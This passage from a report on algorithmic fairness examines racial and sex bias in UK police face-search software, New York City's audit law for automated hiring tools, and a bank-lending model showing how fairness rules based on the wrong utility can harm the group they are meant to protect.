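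At a threshold of 0.8, the false positive rate was 0.04% for white subjects, 4.0% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects. The rate for Black subjects averages 9.9% for women and 0.4% for men, and the men's rate was well below the overall rate of 2.7%. Among Asian subjects, men had a higher rate than women (5.3% against 3.0%), though that difference could easily be due to chance. Women had a much higher rate than men only among Black subjects.

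The size of the disparity depends on how it is measured. At a threshold of 0.8, Black women's false positive rate was almost 100 times white women's, a ratio reported in the press. At 0.7 it was only about five times as high, but the difference had grown from 10 percentage points to 57. An auditor who looked only at ratios would prefer the lower threshold, even though nearly three-quarters of searches there for a Black woman who was not on file returned somebody else. The ratio is also unstable, because white subjects' rate of 0.04% amounts to about one false match in all their searches, and one more or one fewer would change the ratio greatly.

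These rates are grouped by the person in the probe image, but the people harmed are those in the candidate list. The person in the probe image and the false match usually belong to the same group, so most of the false matches for Black women were other Black women. The laboratory also estimated who would appear as the top false candidate if the probe images had the same mix of people as police arrests. At a threshold of 0.7, Black women would be about 1% of the people in the probe images and 9% of the top false candidates, compared with 69% and 29% for White men.

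In absolute numbers, that is still more white men than Black women. The laboratory points out that the mix of people police search for can affect the candidate list more than the algorithm's bias does. But the small number of Black women does not reduce the risk to each Black woman on file, and it would make the group easy to miss in an audit that used the size-weighted score of Kearns and colleagues. With the arrest mix and the error rates at 0.8, Black women's score would be about 0.001, well below a limit of 0.01.

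### Gender Shades and later audits

The best-known earlier audit of this kind, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), tested three commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph, using 1,270 pictures of members of parliament from African and European countries. The programs misclassified 21% to 35% of darker-skinned women and less than 1% of lighter-skinned men. All three companies released new versions. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) found that these had cut the error rate for darker-skinned women by 18 to 30 percentage points. It also found that Amazon's program, which the first audit had not covered, misclassified about 31% of them.

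Guessing somebody's sex is a different task from finding their photograph in a database, so a program could do well at one and badly at the other. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested face matching in 2019 and found higher false positive rates for Black women in searches of American mugshots, though not with every algorithm. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports that by March 2026 at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the US, mostly of Black people, had involved a false face match.

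### Raising the threshold and lowering it again

The Home Office knew about the PND's problem long before the public did. The minister Sarah Jones (2026) told Parliament in a written answer, *Police*, that the laboratory's first findings came in March 2024. Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, the journalists Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (December 2025). The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, then ordered a higher match threshold.

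Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, as the share of searches that returned a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%. The council reversed its decision the following month. In documents that Wilding and Boffey saw, the council acknowledged that the higher threshold significantly reduced the bias by race, age and sex. The documents also record the forces' complaint that "a once effective tactic, returned results of limited benefit".

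The fall from 56% to 14% does not necessarily mean the system lost three-quarters of its usefulness, because a possible match can be false. In the laboratory's test, even a threshold of 0.9 kept 92% of the true matches. If the system performed as well on police images as on the test images, and the new threshold was no higher than 0.9, at most about 15% of searches could have had a true match to find, so most of the possible matches at the old setting would have been false.

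However, police images are often much worse than the laboratory's, and blur lowers the scores of true matches too, so the forces may have lost many real leads. Judging the decision properly would require knowing how many suspects police correctly identified under each setting, and the number of possible matches is a poor substitute for that.

In the test, raising the match threshold from 0.8 to 0.85 would have reduced Black women's false positive rate from 9.9% to 1.2%, and the share of true matches found from 99.0% to 97.4%. On images like these, that looks like a very good compromise.

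Raising the threshold gives every group fewer false matches, so it is not levelling down, at least for people on file. It does create a new disparity in true matches. At 0.9, the software found 87% of them for Black subjects, 91% for white subjects and 98% for Asian subjects. A rule like equal opportunity would count this as a disadvantage for Black people because it treats a positive outcome as a benefit, but most suspects would rather not be found. A missed match harms investigators and the victim, whose race was not part of the test, or the family of a missing person whom police are trying to identify.

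The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold is now in use. According to the Home Office's summary, the software at the police setting finds a true match in over 99% of searches where there is one. In the laboratory's table, that rate corresponds to a threshold of about 0.8 or lower, where Black women's false positive rate was around 10% or more. The summary describes the bias as arising in "a limited set of circumstances".

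The Home Office defends the system mainly by pointing to human review. The software makes no decisions, and a trained operator and an investigating officer must both check a match and look for corroboration. The Home Office also argues that the searches help police identify suspects faster, and identify missing or dead people when other methods would not work. According to the documents that Wilding and Boffey saw, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from PND face searches as of November 2025. This does not show how many people officers questioned because of a false match.

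The data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), learned of the bias only in late November 2025. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner Emily Keaney called this disappointing, given the ICO's regular contact with the Home Office and the police. William Webster, the commissioner for biometrics and surveillance cameras, said that oversight depends on the timely publication of such research. In the *APCC statement on facial recognition evaluation report* by Preston, Lowe and colleagues, elected police and crime commissioners referred to "a concerning in-built bias".

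### How far the test can be trusted

The difference between Black women and Black men is too large to put down to chance, but 60 Black women are not enough to measure it precisely. The standard error on the women's 9.9% rate is 2.6 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 15%.

The test was easier than police work. Its faces were large and mostly in focus, and the PND is about 100 times the size of the test database. Each extra photograph is another opportunity for a false match. Black women presumably make up a smaller share of the PND than of the test database, but even at 1% they would account for 190,000 photographs, about six times as many as in the test. The false positive rate at a given threshold could therefore be higher in practice.

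The laboratory did not test human review. Operators presumably reject many false candidates, but these results do not show whether operators reject them equally well for every group. A false match with a high score is likely to resemble the person in the probe image, which makes the error harder for a human to catch.

The laboratory did not identify the cause of the gap. Unequal numbers of photographs on file cannot explain it, because the test database was balanced. Cognitec might have trained the software on too few Black women, or the images might show less usable detail in darker skin. Age could also account for part of the gap if the groups differed in age, because people under 42 had far more false positives than older people and the laboratory analysed age separately from race and sex.

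### The replacement

The Home Office has bought a new algorithm from another company, Idemia. The laboratory tested it on the same 401 people and reported the results in *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025). Every true match scored at least 3,981 and every false one at most 3,051, on a scale unrelated to Cognitec's. With any threshold between those two scores, the software made no errors for any group.

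This result is impressive, but the laboratory found the error-free range using the same searches on which it reports perfect accuracy. A new set of people might include some whose scores would cause errors within that range. The sample is also small. If 5% of Black women were prone to false matches at this setting, there would still be about a 1 in 20 chance that a sample of 60 included none of them.

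Outside the error-free range, the gap returns but is smaller. The two scales are not comparable, but one can compare the algorithms at thresholds where their overall false positive rates are similar.

| Algorithm and threshold | Everyone | Black women | Black men | White women | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitec, 0.80 | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Idemia, 2,212 | 2.0% | 3.8% | 0.8% | 1.1% | 1.9% |
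| Cognitec, 0.75 | 13.1% | 38.5% | 6.2% | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| Idemia, 1,860 | 10.0% | 15.6% | 7.5% | 7.9% | 7.8% |

A different model gave much better results on the same faces and the same database, so most of Cognitec's error for Black women was avoidable. The trade-off between catching suspects and protecting Black women depended partly on the software the police had bought.

The Home Office says the new algorithm has no statistically significant bias, but with so few people in each group, a substantial gap can fail to reach significance. The laboratory treats a system as equitable if the differences between groups are absent, not statistically significant or of no consequence to the people affected. At a threshold of 2,010, Idemia's false positive rate was 9.1% for Black women and 3.6% for Black men, and the variation across race and sex was not statistically significant. A substantial gap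 can also pass the "optimist" test of Himmelreich and colleagues when groups are this small.

The choice of threshold will matter for this algorithm too. If blurred CCTV images give true matches scores below 3,000, forces will again have a reason to seek a lower threshold, as they did successfully in 2024.

The Home Office planned to test Idemia's algorithm in operation in early 2026 and bring it into service that year. It is unclear whether Idemia's algorithm has replaced Cognitec's in the PND. A 2026 briefing by POST, Parliament's science and technology office, lists both companies among the main suppliers to UK police.

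### What inspectors found in 2026

When the Home Office published the test in December 2025, it had already asked the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, to inspect retrospective face searches. Jones told Parliament the following month that the inspectors would also look at whether the bias had affected anyone. The inspectorate published its report on November 11, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Facial Recognition Wrongful Arrest Risk, HMICFRS* (2026), which relays coverage in the Guardian, the inspectors found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities during the period they examined, despite promises to replace it.

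The inspectors also found weaknesses in the human review on which the Home Office relies. Some investigators did not know that a match was only a lead and needed corroboration. In a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on a match and took inappropriate action. Users uploaded blurred probe images and images with several faces. Forces had also kept custody photographs that they should have deleted, which exposes the people in them to false matches.

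Police made 291,341 retrospective searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match, according to *Facial recognition technology* (CaraComp, 2026). CaraComp, which sells face comparison software, attributes the figures to the inspectorate. The 74% may not be directly comparable with the earlier 56%, but it is far higher than the 14% that forces got under the stricter threshold.

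Essex Police has been more cautious with a related technology, live face recognition, which scans passers-by in real time. The force paused its use after a study found that it was significantly more likely to identify Black people than others, as Wilding and Booth reported in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*. The ICO confirmed the pause in *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026).

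The inspectors complained that no comprehensive statute governs police use of face recognition. A week before their report, the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) announced new legal safeguards and an independent watchdog to oversee how police use it.

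## New York City's hiring law and its test for intersecting groups

New York City requires employers that screen job applicants with automated tools to publish how often those tools select people of each sex, each race and each combination of the two. A federal court refused to consider sex and race in combination fifty years ago.

In that case, five Black women sued General Motors over its practice of laying off the most recent hires first. The company had hired no Black women before 1964, so those it hired later had little seniority and lost their jobs in a recession. It had hired white women earlier, which the court took as evidence against sex discrimination. It had also hired Black men. The court ruled in 1976 that the women could sue over race or over sex, "but not a combination of both". The appeals court quoted those words in *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis*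 and upheld the decision only in part.

The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw developed the idea of intersectionality in 1989 from this case and others like it. She argued that courts treated Black men as the model for race discrimination and white women as the model for sex discrimination, and so missed harms specific to Black women. A US appeals court had already held in *Jefferies v. Harris County Community Action Association* (1980) that an employer can discriminate against Black women without discriminating against Black men or white women. Another took the same view of Asian women in *Lam v. University of Hawaii* (1994). A plaintiff still needs evidence about the specific combination of race and sex, and New York's audits could supply some.

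### Which tools, and what employers must do

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) applies to software that scores, classifies or recommends candidates for a job or promotion and substantially assists or replaces human discretion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing it in July 2023.

DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) limits "substantially assist" to cases where the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives a tool's score and an interviewer's rating equal weight therefore falls outside the law. The agency's guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), also excludes an employer that uses a tool only to search a bank of résumés for people to invite.

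Before an employer uses a covered tool, the tool must have been audited within the past year. The auditor cannot work for, or have a financial interest in, the employer or the tool's vendor. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and give candidates who live in the city ten business days' notice. The auditor uses records of the tool's past decisions, which may come from several employers, or test data if there are too few records.

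The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of use counts as a separate violation, so an employer that used an unaudited tool for a year could owe roughly $180,000 to $550,000.

### The impact ratio

The audit's main figure is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

The auditor calculates it separately by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. Suppose a tool screens 1,000 applicants.

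| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 600 | 300 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Women | 400 | 180 | 45% | 0.90 |
| White | 700 | 350 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Black | 300 | 130 | 43% | 0.87 |
| White men | 400 | 200 | 50% | 1.00 |
| White women | 300 | 150 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Black men | 200 | 100 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Black women | 100 | 30 | 30% | 0.60 |

Under the four-fifths rule, US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. The ratios for women and for Black applicants are both well above 0.8, but the ratio for Black women is far below it. The tool would have to select ten more Black women to reach 0.8. The federal rule refers to "any race, sex, or ethnic group" and does not mention combinations, so New York's third calculation goes further than the federal rule.

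DCWP's worked example shows the same pattern. Among 2,571 applicants, women have an impact ratio of 0.979 and every racial group has a ratio of at least 0.84. Native American women have the only ratio below 0.8, at 0.789. The tool selected seven of the 17 who applied, and selecting one more would have raised their ratio to 0.90.

### Leaving out groups under 2%

An auditor could omit that ratio because the rules let auditors exclude any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, and Native American women are 0.7% of this example. The auditor must justify the exclusion and still publish the category's number of applicants and selection rate, so readers can calculate the ratio.

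A cut-off by share is a poor way to deal with the noise in small groups. In another of DCWP's examples, with only 168 applicants, the four Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander men cannot be left out because they make up 2.4% of the data. With 100,000 applicants, an auditor could exclude a group of 1,900, even though that is enough people to estimate a selection rate to within a few percentage points. A minimum number of people would make more sense. The cut-off has the same bias against small populations as the size-weighted score of Kearns and colleagues, though the underlying figures remain public.

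### What a good ratio can hide

The impact ratio measures selection rates, not accuracy, so it is a relaxed form of demographic parity and shares its weakness. An employer could choose carefully among white applicants and carelessly among Black applicants and still score 1.00, as long as it selected both groups at the same rate. Because the baseline is the most selected group, an employer can also improve its ratios by levelling down, which means selecting fewer people from that group.

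For tools that give scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, argue that this measure cannot reliably detect bias because it ignores the rest of the distribution. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1.00 for both groups, but if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers and all of them are men, no woman gets an interview.

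Missing data can change the result too. Many applicants do not state their race or sex, and DCWP forbids auditors to infer either. In the agency's first example, the tool assessed 250 people whose race or sex was unknown. The impact ratio for Black men is 0.806 without them. If just two of the 250 were Black men whom the tool rejected, and the rates for other groups stayed the same, the ratio would fall below 0.8.

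When several employers pool their records for one audit, the combined ratio can mask a poor ratio at one of them. The rules are also unclear about scope. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that they do not specify whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole hiring process. An audit of the tool alone could find that it passes equal shares of every group, and miss that a recruiter then rejects most of the Black women.

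The required categories are limited to sex, race and ethnicity. An audit need not reveal anything about older women or disabled Black men.

### What employers have published

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours looking for these audit reports and found 44, covering 116 audits from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, though more than 98% use software to manage applications, according to an industry report. Such software does not always meet the law's definition of a covered tool, so the difference does not show how many companies broke the law.

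According to Gerchick and colleagues, an earlier study by Wright and colleagues (2024), *Null Compliance*, found 13 distinct audit reports. The reports contained 386 impact ratios, of which 96% were above 0.8, presumably counting only those with a value. About 20% had missing information, mostly for Indigenous groups. So the groups that auditors may leave out are often the ones without usable figures.

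The 96% offers little reassurance because the published audits are likely to be better than the unseen ones. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools, so a missing audit does not prove a violation, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". Employers with bad ratios also have the most to lose by publishing them. Consumer Reports' *New Research* quotes the researchers' concern that lawyers may consider breaking the law less risky than giving evidence to people who could sue.

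When Gerchick and colleagues allowed for applicants with missing demographic data, they found that many tools could breach the four-fifths rule, even among those with published audits. Some employers or auditors had also replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address, which makes it hard to track a tool over time.

### Enforcement

The New York state comptroller reviewed DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). When the comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, 75% of the calls did not reach DCWP. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a vendor's blog post, reports that the agency had received two complaints in two years. The agency found one problem in its own check of companies, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17.

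Relying on complaints was unlikely to work well, because applicants usually learn about a tool from the employer's notice, and employers that ignore the law don't give one.

DCWP has promised to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The agency also has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, and a larger budget. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. The city has separately ordered a study of how such tools affect employees, under *Local Law 25 of 2026*.

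### Should there be a minimum ratio?

Local Law 144 guarantees applicants information but sets no minimum impact ratio. DCWP confirms that the law does not require employers to take any specific action, whatever the audit shows. In one of the agency's examples, a tool that scores "culture fit" gives Asian women an impact ratio of 0.33. The employer could publish that figure and keep using the tool, unless another law prohibited it. Candidates who object can ask for a different selection process, but this law does not require the employer to offer one.

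Lawmakers have good reasons not to make 0.8 a legal minimum. Each audit covers a dozen or more intersecting groups, and rates for small groups are so noisy that many fair tools would fail by chance. Employers also have limited ways to comply, because federal law forbids them to adjust test scores or use different cut-offs by race or sex. Some might go back to unaided human judgement, which the law does not require them to audit. Under a disclosure rule, a low ratio can instead prompt someone to ask whether the tool measures anything the job requires.

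Disclosure only helps if somebody sees the figures and can act on them. The worst employers can withhold their figures, and applicants who need work can't easily refuse. A minimum ratio would give a regulator something to enforce, but under the enforcement the comptroller described, it would mainly have burdened the few companies that published their results. A central public register of audits, which Gerchick and colleagues recommend, looks like a better first step. An employer with a low ratio for a large enough group could then be required to justify the tool.

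### The laws behind the audit

Without a minimum ratio, protection depends on discrimination law. The most relevant part in the United States is disparate impact under the Civil Rights Act, which can make an employer liable for a practice that disproportionately excludes a protected group, even if the employer did not intend it to, unless the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business. The four-fifths rule is only a rough guide to when a disparity deserves attention.

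An executive order in April 2025 told federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (Burrows, 2026) describes the administration as attacking a foundational protection. Burrows used to chair the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces these rules. The order did not repeal the statute, and workers can still sue. Black women who sue without a federal agency's support need public data more, and Local Law 144 provides it only when employers comply.

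At the state level, Illinois has amended its Human Rights Act to expressly regulate employers' use of AI (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026).

European law has been slower to recognise combined claims. In *Parris v Trinity College Dublin* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice held that a pension rule could not discriminate by age and sexual orientation combined if it did not discriminate by either alone. This is close to the reasoning in the General Motors case. The EU's 2023 directive on pay transparency does recognise discrimination based on sex combined with another protected characteristic, but it does not require employers to collect data on the other characteristic. An employer may therefore have no duty to check whether it underpays Black women.

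In the UK, section 14 of the Equality Act 2010 would allow a claim based on two characteristics combined, but no government had brought it into force by 2025. It would cover only direct discrimination, where an employer treats someone worse because of those characteristics. A screening tool that applied the same rule to everyone but rejected most Black women would probably not be covered.

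## A bank, a regulator and a loan rule: how equalising the wrong utility hurts the group it protects

New York's impact ratio counts every selection as an equal benefit to the person selected. Ben-Porat and colleagues use a model of a bank, its borrowers and a regulator to prove that a rule based on such an assumption can hurt the group it was supposed to help if the assumption is wrong. They also prove that a rule based on rough assumptions does not harm that group as long as it correctly identifies which group is worse off.

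### Borrowers, bank and regulator

Each borrower in the model belongs to group 0 or group 1 and has other features, such as income and credit history. Some borrowers would repay a loan and others would default, but nobody knows in advance which. A borrower who gets a loan receives a utility v, which can depend on the features, the group and whether the borrower repays. A borrower who is refused receives 0. The model assumes that v is at least 0 on average for each type of borrower, because nobody would apply for a loan they expected to make them worse off.

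The bank cares only about revenue. It knows the chance p that each type of borrower will repay. If a repaid loan earns the bank G and a default costs it L, the average profit on a loan is

r = G × p − L × (1 − p) = (G + L) × (p − t), where t = L/(G + L)

Without a rule, the bank lends to everybody whose chance of repaying is above a threshold t. If it gains 1 from a repaid loan and loses 2 from a default, t is 2/3.

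This policy can deny loans to a whole group that is as creditworthy as the other. In one of the paper's examples, half of each group would repay. The features show exactly who would repay in group 1, but in group 0 they only separate people with a 60% chance of repaying from people with a 40% chance. A bank with a cut-off of 2/3 lends to half of group 1 and to nobody in group 0.

A regulator might respond by requiring the bank to give both groups the same welfare. But the regulator cannot observe v, which depends on people's private circumstances, so it has to assume some other utility u. The bank must then make the average of u the same in both groups, counting 0 for everyone it refuses.

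Demographic parity is the version with u = 1 for every loan, since the average of u is then the share of the group that gets a loan. For equal opportunity, u is 0 for a loan that ends in default. For a repaid loan, u is 1 divided by the share of the group that would repay. The average of u is then

(share of the group that gets a loan and repays) ÷ (share of the group that would repay)

which is the approval rate among creditworthy borrowers. Ben-Porat and colleagues also describe a variant that weights each repaid loan by the amount of money the borrower needs.

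These assumptions are often unrealistic. *When fairness metrics fail* (Fadina and Schmidt, 2024) describes a hypothetical college that admits 80% of applicants from each of two groups. In the first group, 90% of admitted students finish their degree, compared with 70% in the second. If a completed degree is worth 170,000 and any other outcome is worth nothing, the groups' average welfare differs by 0.8 × 0.2 × 170,000 = 27,200, even though the college satisfies demographic parity. Admitting every applicant from the second group would still leave a gap of 3,400. If students who drop out also owe 60,000 in loans, the gap under equal admission rates rises to 36,800.

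The cost of a refusal can differ between groups too, as *First-See-Then-Design* (2026) points out, because disadvantaged applicants often have fewer alternatives.

Equal opportunity has a further problem, because a decision can change who counts as qualified. *Fairness Through Counterfactual Utilities* (Blandin and Kash, 2021) gives the example of offenders who would reoffend only if a court imprisoned them. If an algorithm leads the court to imprison them, they reoffend and look unqualified for release, so the rule no longer covers them. Blandin and Kash would count people as qualified if some available decision would have been good for both them and the decision-maker. A regulator would then have to estimate what would have happened under decisions that nobody took.

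### How the bank complies

The regulator sets the rule, but the bank chooses how to satisfy it, and it picks the most profitable way. Ben-Porat and colleagues show that the bank lends to a borrower in group a if

r > λₐ × (the borrower's average assumed utility)

and refuses if r is smaller. In a tie, it may lend to some of these borrowers and refuse others at random. The number λₐ is the slope of the bank's revenue from group a, or how much that revenue changes for each extra unit of assumed welfare. If the rule pushes a group above the welfare level the bank would have chosen, λₐ is negative and the bank makes some loss-making loans in that group. If the rule pushes the group below that level, λₐ is positive and the bank turns down some profitable borrowers.

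Under demographic parity, the condition becomes p > t + λₐ/(G + L), so the rule raises or lowers the group's cut-off by a fixed amount. Under equal opportunity, a loan's assumed utility is proportional to p, so the rule multiplies the cut-off by a constant. Either way, if G and L are the same for all borrowers, the bank has one cut-off for each group.

### A rule that takes loans from the worse-off group

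Ben-Porat and colleagues' main example has two groups of equal size, each with three equally common types of borrower. The bank gains 1 from a repaid loan and loses 2 from a default. The numbers below assume 2,100 people in each group.

| Group | Type | Borrowers | Chance of repaying | Average profit per loan | Loan without a rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | First | 700 | 3/4 | 0.25 | Yes |
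| 0 | Second | 700 | 3/4 | 0.25 | Yes |
| 0 | Third | 700 | 1/4 | −1.25 | No |
| 1 | First | 700 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 1 | Second | 700 | 0 | −2 | No |
| 1 | Third | 700 | 0 | −2 | No |

The bank lends to 2/3 of group 0 and 1/3 of group 1. In this example everyone values a loan equally (v = 1), so group 1 is the disadvantaged group.

The regulator does not know this and imposes equal opportunity. Group 0 contains 1,225 people who would repay, and the bank lends to 1,050 of them, or 6/7. In group 1 it lends to all 700 people who would repay, so by the regulator's measure, group 0 needs help.

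The bank could help group 0 by lending to its third type as well. Of those 700 borrowers, 175 would repay and 525 would default, so the bank would lose 875. Alternatively, it could refuse 100 of the 700 good borrowers in group 1, who are all certain to repay, and give up a profit of only 100. The bank chooses to refuse them, so group 1's approval rate falls from 1/3 to 2/7, while group 0's stays at 2/3.

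The paper explains the bank's choice by comparing the loss of 1.25 on a bad loan with the profit of 1 on a good one. The actual difference is much larger, because the bank would have to make seven bad loans in group 0 to close as much of the gap as one refusal in group 1. The bank cannot easily lend to the remaining good borrowers in group 0, because it cannot tell them apart from those who would default, who outnumber them three to one.

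The disadvantaged group is more exposed to this kind of harm when it is a minority. If group 1 were more than 8.75 times as large as group 0, refusing its members would cost the bank more than lending to group 0's third type, so group 1 would keep its loans.

The regulator's error comes from dividing by the share of each group that would repay, not from treating defaulted loans as worthless. Because only a third of group 1 would repay, each repaid loan there counts as 3, compared with about 1.7 in group 0. If the regulator had simply counted 1 for each repaid loan and 0 for each default, group 0's welfare would be 0.50 and group 1's 0.33, and it would have identified the right group.

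The example also depends on borrowers valuing loans they will not repay. If a default did as much harm as a repaid loan did good, both groups would start with a welfare of 1/3, and if it did more harm, group 1 would be the better-off group. The assumption that borrowers value all loans equally is plausible for emergency cash but less so for a mortgage.

Similar harm can occur with real data. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) examines predictive parity using COMPAS, a risk score that helps US judges estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. One version of this rule requires that the share of detained people who would have reoffended be the same in each group, and another requires the same for released people. With one exception, the optimal way to comply was to detain a larger fraction of the disadvantaged group than without the rule. In some cases, it was optimal to detain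 almost all of that group. Predictive parity compares only the people who receive a given decision, so it is not a welfare-equalising rule, and the positive result of Ben-Porat and colleagues does not cover it.

### When a rough assumption is good enough

According to that result, a welfare-equalising rule never leaves the disadvantaged group with lower true welfare than it would have if the bank faced no rule, as long as u and v agree on which group is disadvantaged. The regulator can be badly wrong about how much people value loans, provided it ranks the two groups correctly.

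The proof begins with the highest revenue the bank can earn from one group at each level of assumed welfare. This revenue is a concave function of welfare because the bank can randomise between lending policies. Suppose one policy gives the group a welfare of 0.2 and another gives it 0.6. If the bank tosses a coin for each applicant to choose between them, welfare is 0.4 and revenue is the average of the two policies' revenues, so the best policy for a welfare of 0.4 must earn at least that much. Since the function is concave, revenue rises to a single peak, at the welfare the group would have without a rule, and then falls.

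Each group has its own curve, and the rule requires the bank to choose the same welfare level on both. Below both peaks, the curves are rising, so the bank would earn more by increasing welfare. Above both peaks, they are falling, so it would earn more by reducing welfare. The bank therefore chooses a level between the two peaks. Assumed welfare rises or stays the same for the group that had the lower level, and falls or stays the same for the other group.

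The same argument applies to individual borrowers. In the group that moves up, λₐ is zero or negative, so every borrower who was profitable enough to get a loan before still gets one, and some others may gain one. Since loans have non-negative value on average for every type of borrower, the group's true welfare cannot fall, however wrong u is about the amounts. If u and v agree on which group is disadvantaged, the group that moves up is the one that needed protection.

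If they disagree, the reverse argument applies, and the group that is really disadvantaged can only lose loans or get the same number as before, as happened to group 1 in the example.

The guarantee rules out harm but does not ensure a benefit. In the example, the regulator wanted to help group 0, but the group gained nothing. Even when the regulator identifies the right group, the bank may find it cheapest to equalise by making the better-off group worse off.

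Before imposing a rule, a regulator can check whether several plausible measures of welfare rank the groups in the same order. In the example, group 1 had a lower approval rate overall but a higher one among good borrowers, which should have been a warning. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) proves that whenever a bank lends to a smaller share of the disadvantaged group but a larger share of its creditworthy members, equal opportunity reduces lending to that group. The paper attributes this to high inequality within the group. Group 1 is an extreme case, since its members are certain either to repay or to default.

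Ben-Porat and colleagues also give a numerical condition under which u and v must agree on which group is disadvantaged. If u is never off by more than a factor of α for any kind of borrower, it is enough that one group's assumed welfare is more than α² times the other's.

With α = 2, the assumed welfares must differ by more than a factor of four to guarantee that the true welfares are in the same order. If the assumed welfares are 0.10 and 0.50, the first group's true welfare is at most 0.20 and the second's is at least 0.25. But if they are 0.20 and 0.50, the true welfares could be 0.40 and 0.25, and the regulator might be helping the wrong group.

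This condition is strict in practice. For two groups whose assumed welfares have a ratio of 0.8, the level at which US regulators start to worry about a hiring test, α would have to be below about 1.12, so the regulator would need to know everybody's utility to within about 12%. The condition covers the worst case, in which all of the regulator's errors overstate one group's welfare and understate the other's, so a rule that fails it may still help.

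### A subgroup of the better-off sex

The theorem's guarantee covers the disadvantaged group as a whole and each of its members who already had a loan. It does not cover people in the other group, some of whom may be worse off than anyone it covers. The following example, invented for this report, shows how this can happen.

A bank has 1,000 female and 1,000 male applicants. It again gains 1 from a repaid loan and loses 2 from a default. Of the women, 600 have a 90% chance of repaying and 400 have a 50% chance. Of the men, 800 belong to an ethnic majority and all have a 90% chance. The other 200 men belong to a minority, of whom 100 have a 70% chance and 100 have a 50% chance. All the applicants value a loan equally.

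Without a rule, the bank lends to everybody above 2/3, which is 60% of women and 90% of men, but only 50% of minority men. A regulator then requires equal approval rates for women and men. This rule, demographic parity, assumes that everybody values a loan equally. That is true here, so there is no utility mismatch.

To close the gap of 300 loans, the bank can refuse men or accept more women. It first refuses the 100 minority men with a 70% chance of repaying, because they earn it only 0.1 each. The next least profitable men earn it 0.7 each, whereas an extra loan to a woman with a 50% chance of repaying loses 0.5, so the bank closes the rest of the gap by making 200 extra loans to women. It then approves 80% of each sex.

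| | Women | Majority men | Minority men | Bank's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 60% | 100% | 50% | 990 |
| Equal approval by sex | 80% | 100% | 0% | 880 |
| Equal approval for all three groups | 60% | 60% | 60% | 756 |

Women gain, as the theorem implies. Minority men, who already had the lowest approval rate, now get no loans. In the bank's formula, λₐ is −0.5 for women and +0.5 for men, which moves the cut-off from 67% to 50% for women and 83% for men. The bank now refuses minority men with a 70% chance of repaying but lends to women with a 50% chance.

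An audit by sex would find nothing wrong. Kearns and colleagues' audit would detect the problem if it included minority men as a group, because their score would be 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08.

The regulator could instead require equal approval rates for women, majority men and minority men. The bank would then approve 60% of each group, as the last row shows. Minority men would gain 20 loans, majority men would lose 320, and women would gain nothing. With three groups, the argument from the curves still guarantees that the group with the lowest starting rate does not lose, but it no longer determines what happens to a group in the middle.

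The result also depends on the size of the groups. If minority men were 10% of men instead of 20%, the bank would comply with the three-group rule by lending to everybody, because refusing so many profitable majority men would cost more than the bad loans.

The rule by sex costs the bank 11% of its profit, and the three-group rule costs it 24%. Ben-Porat and colleagues do not estimate the bank's loss or the advantaged group's, and leave both to later work. *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* (2026) studies a related equality rule. It defines the price of fairness as the largest fraction of the decision-maker's utility that the rule can remove, across all populations, and proves that this price can be high even when the two groups are almost identical.

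### Using group membership

The theorem also assumes that the bank knows each borrower's group and can set different cut-offs for different groups, which the law may not allow.

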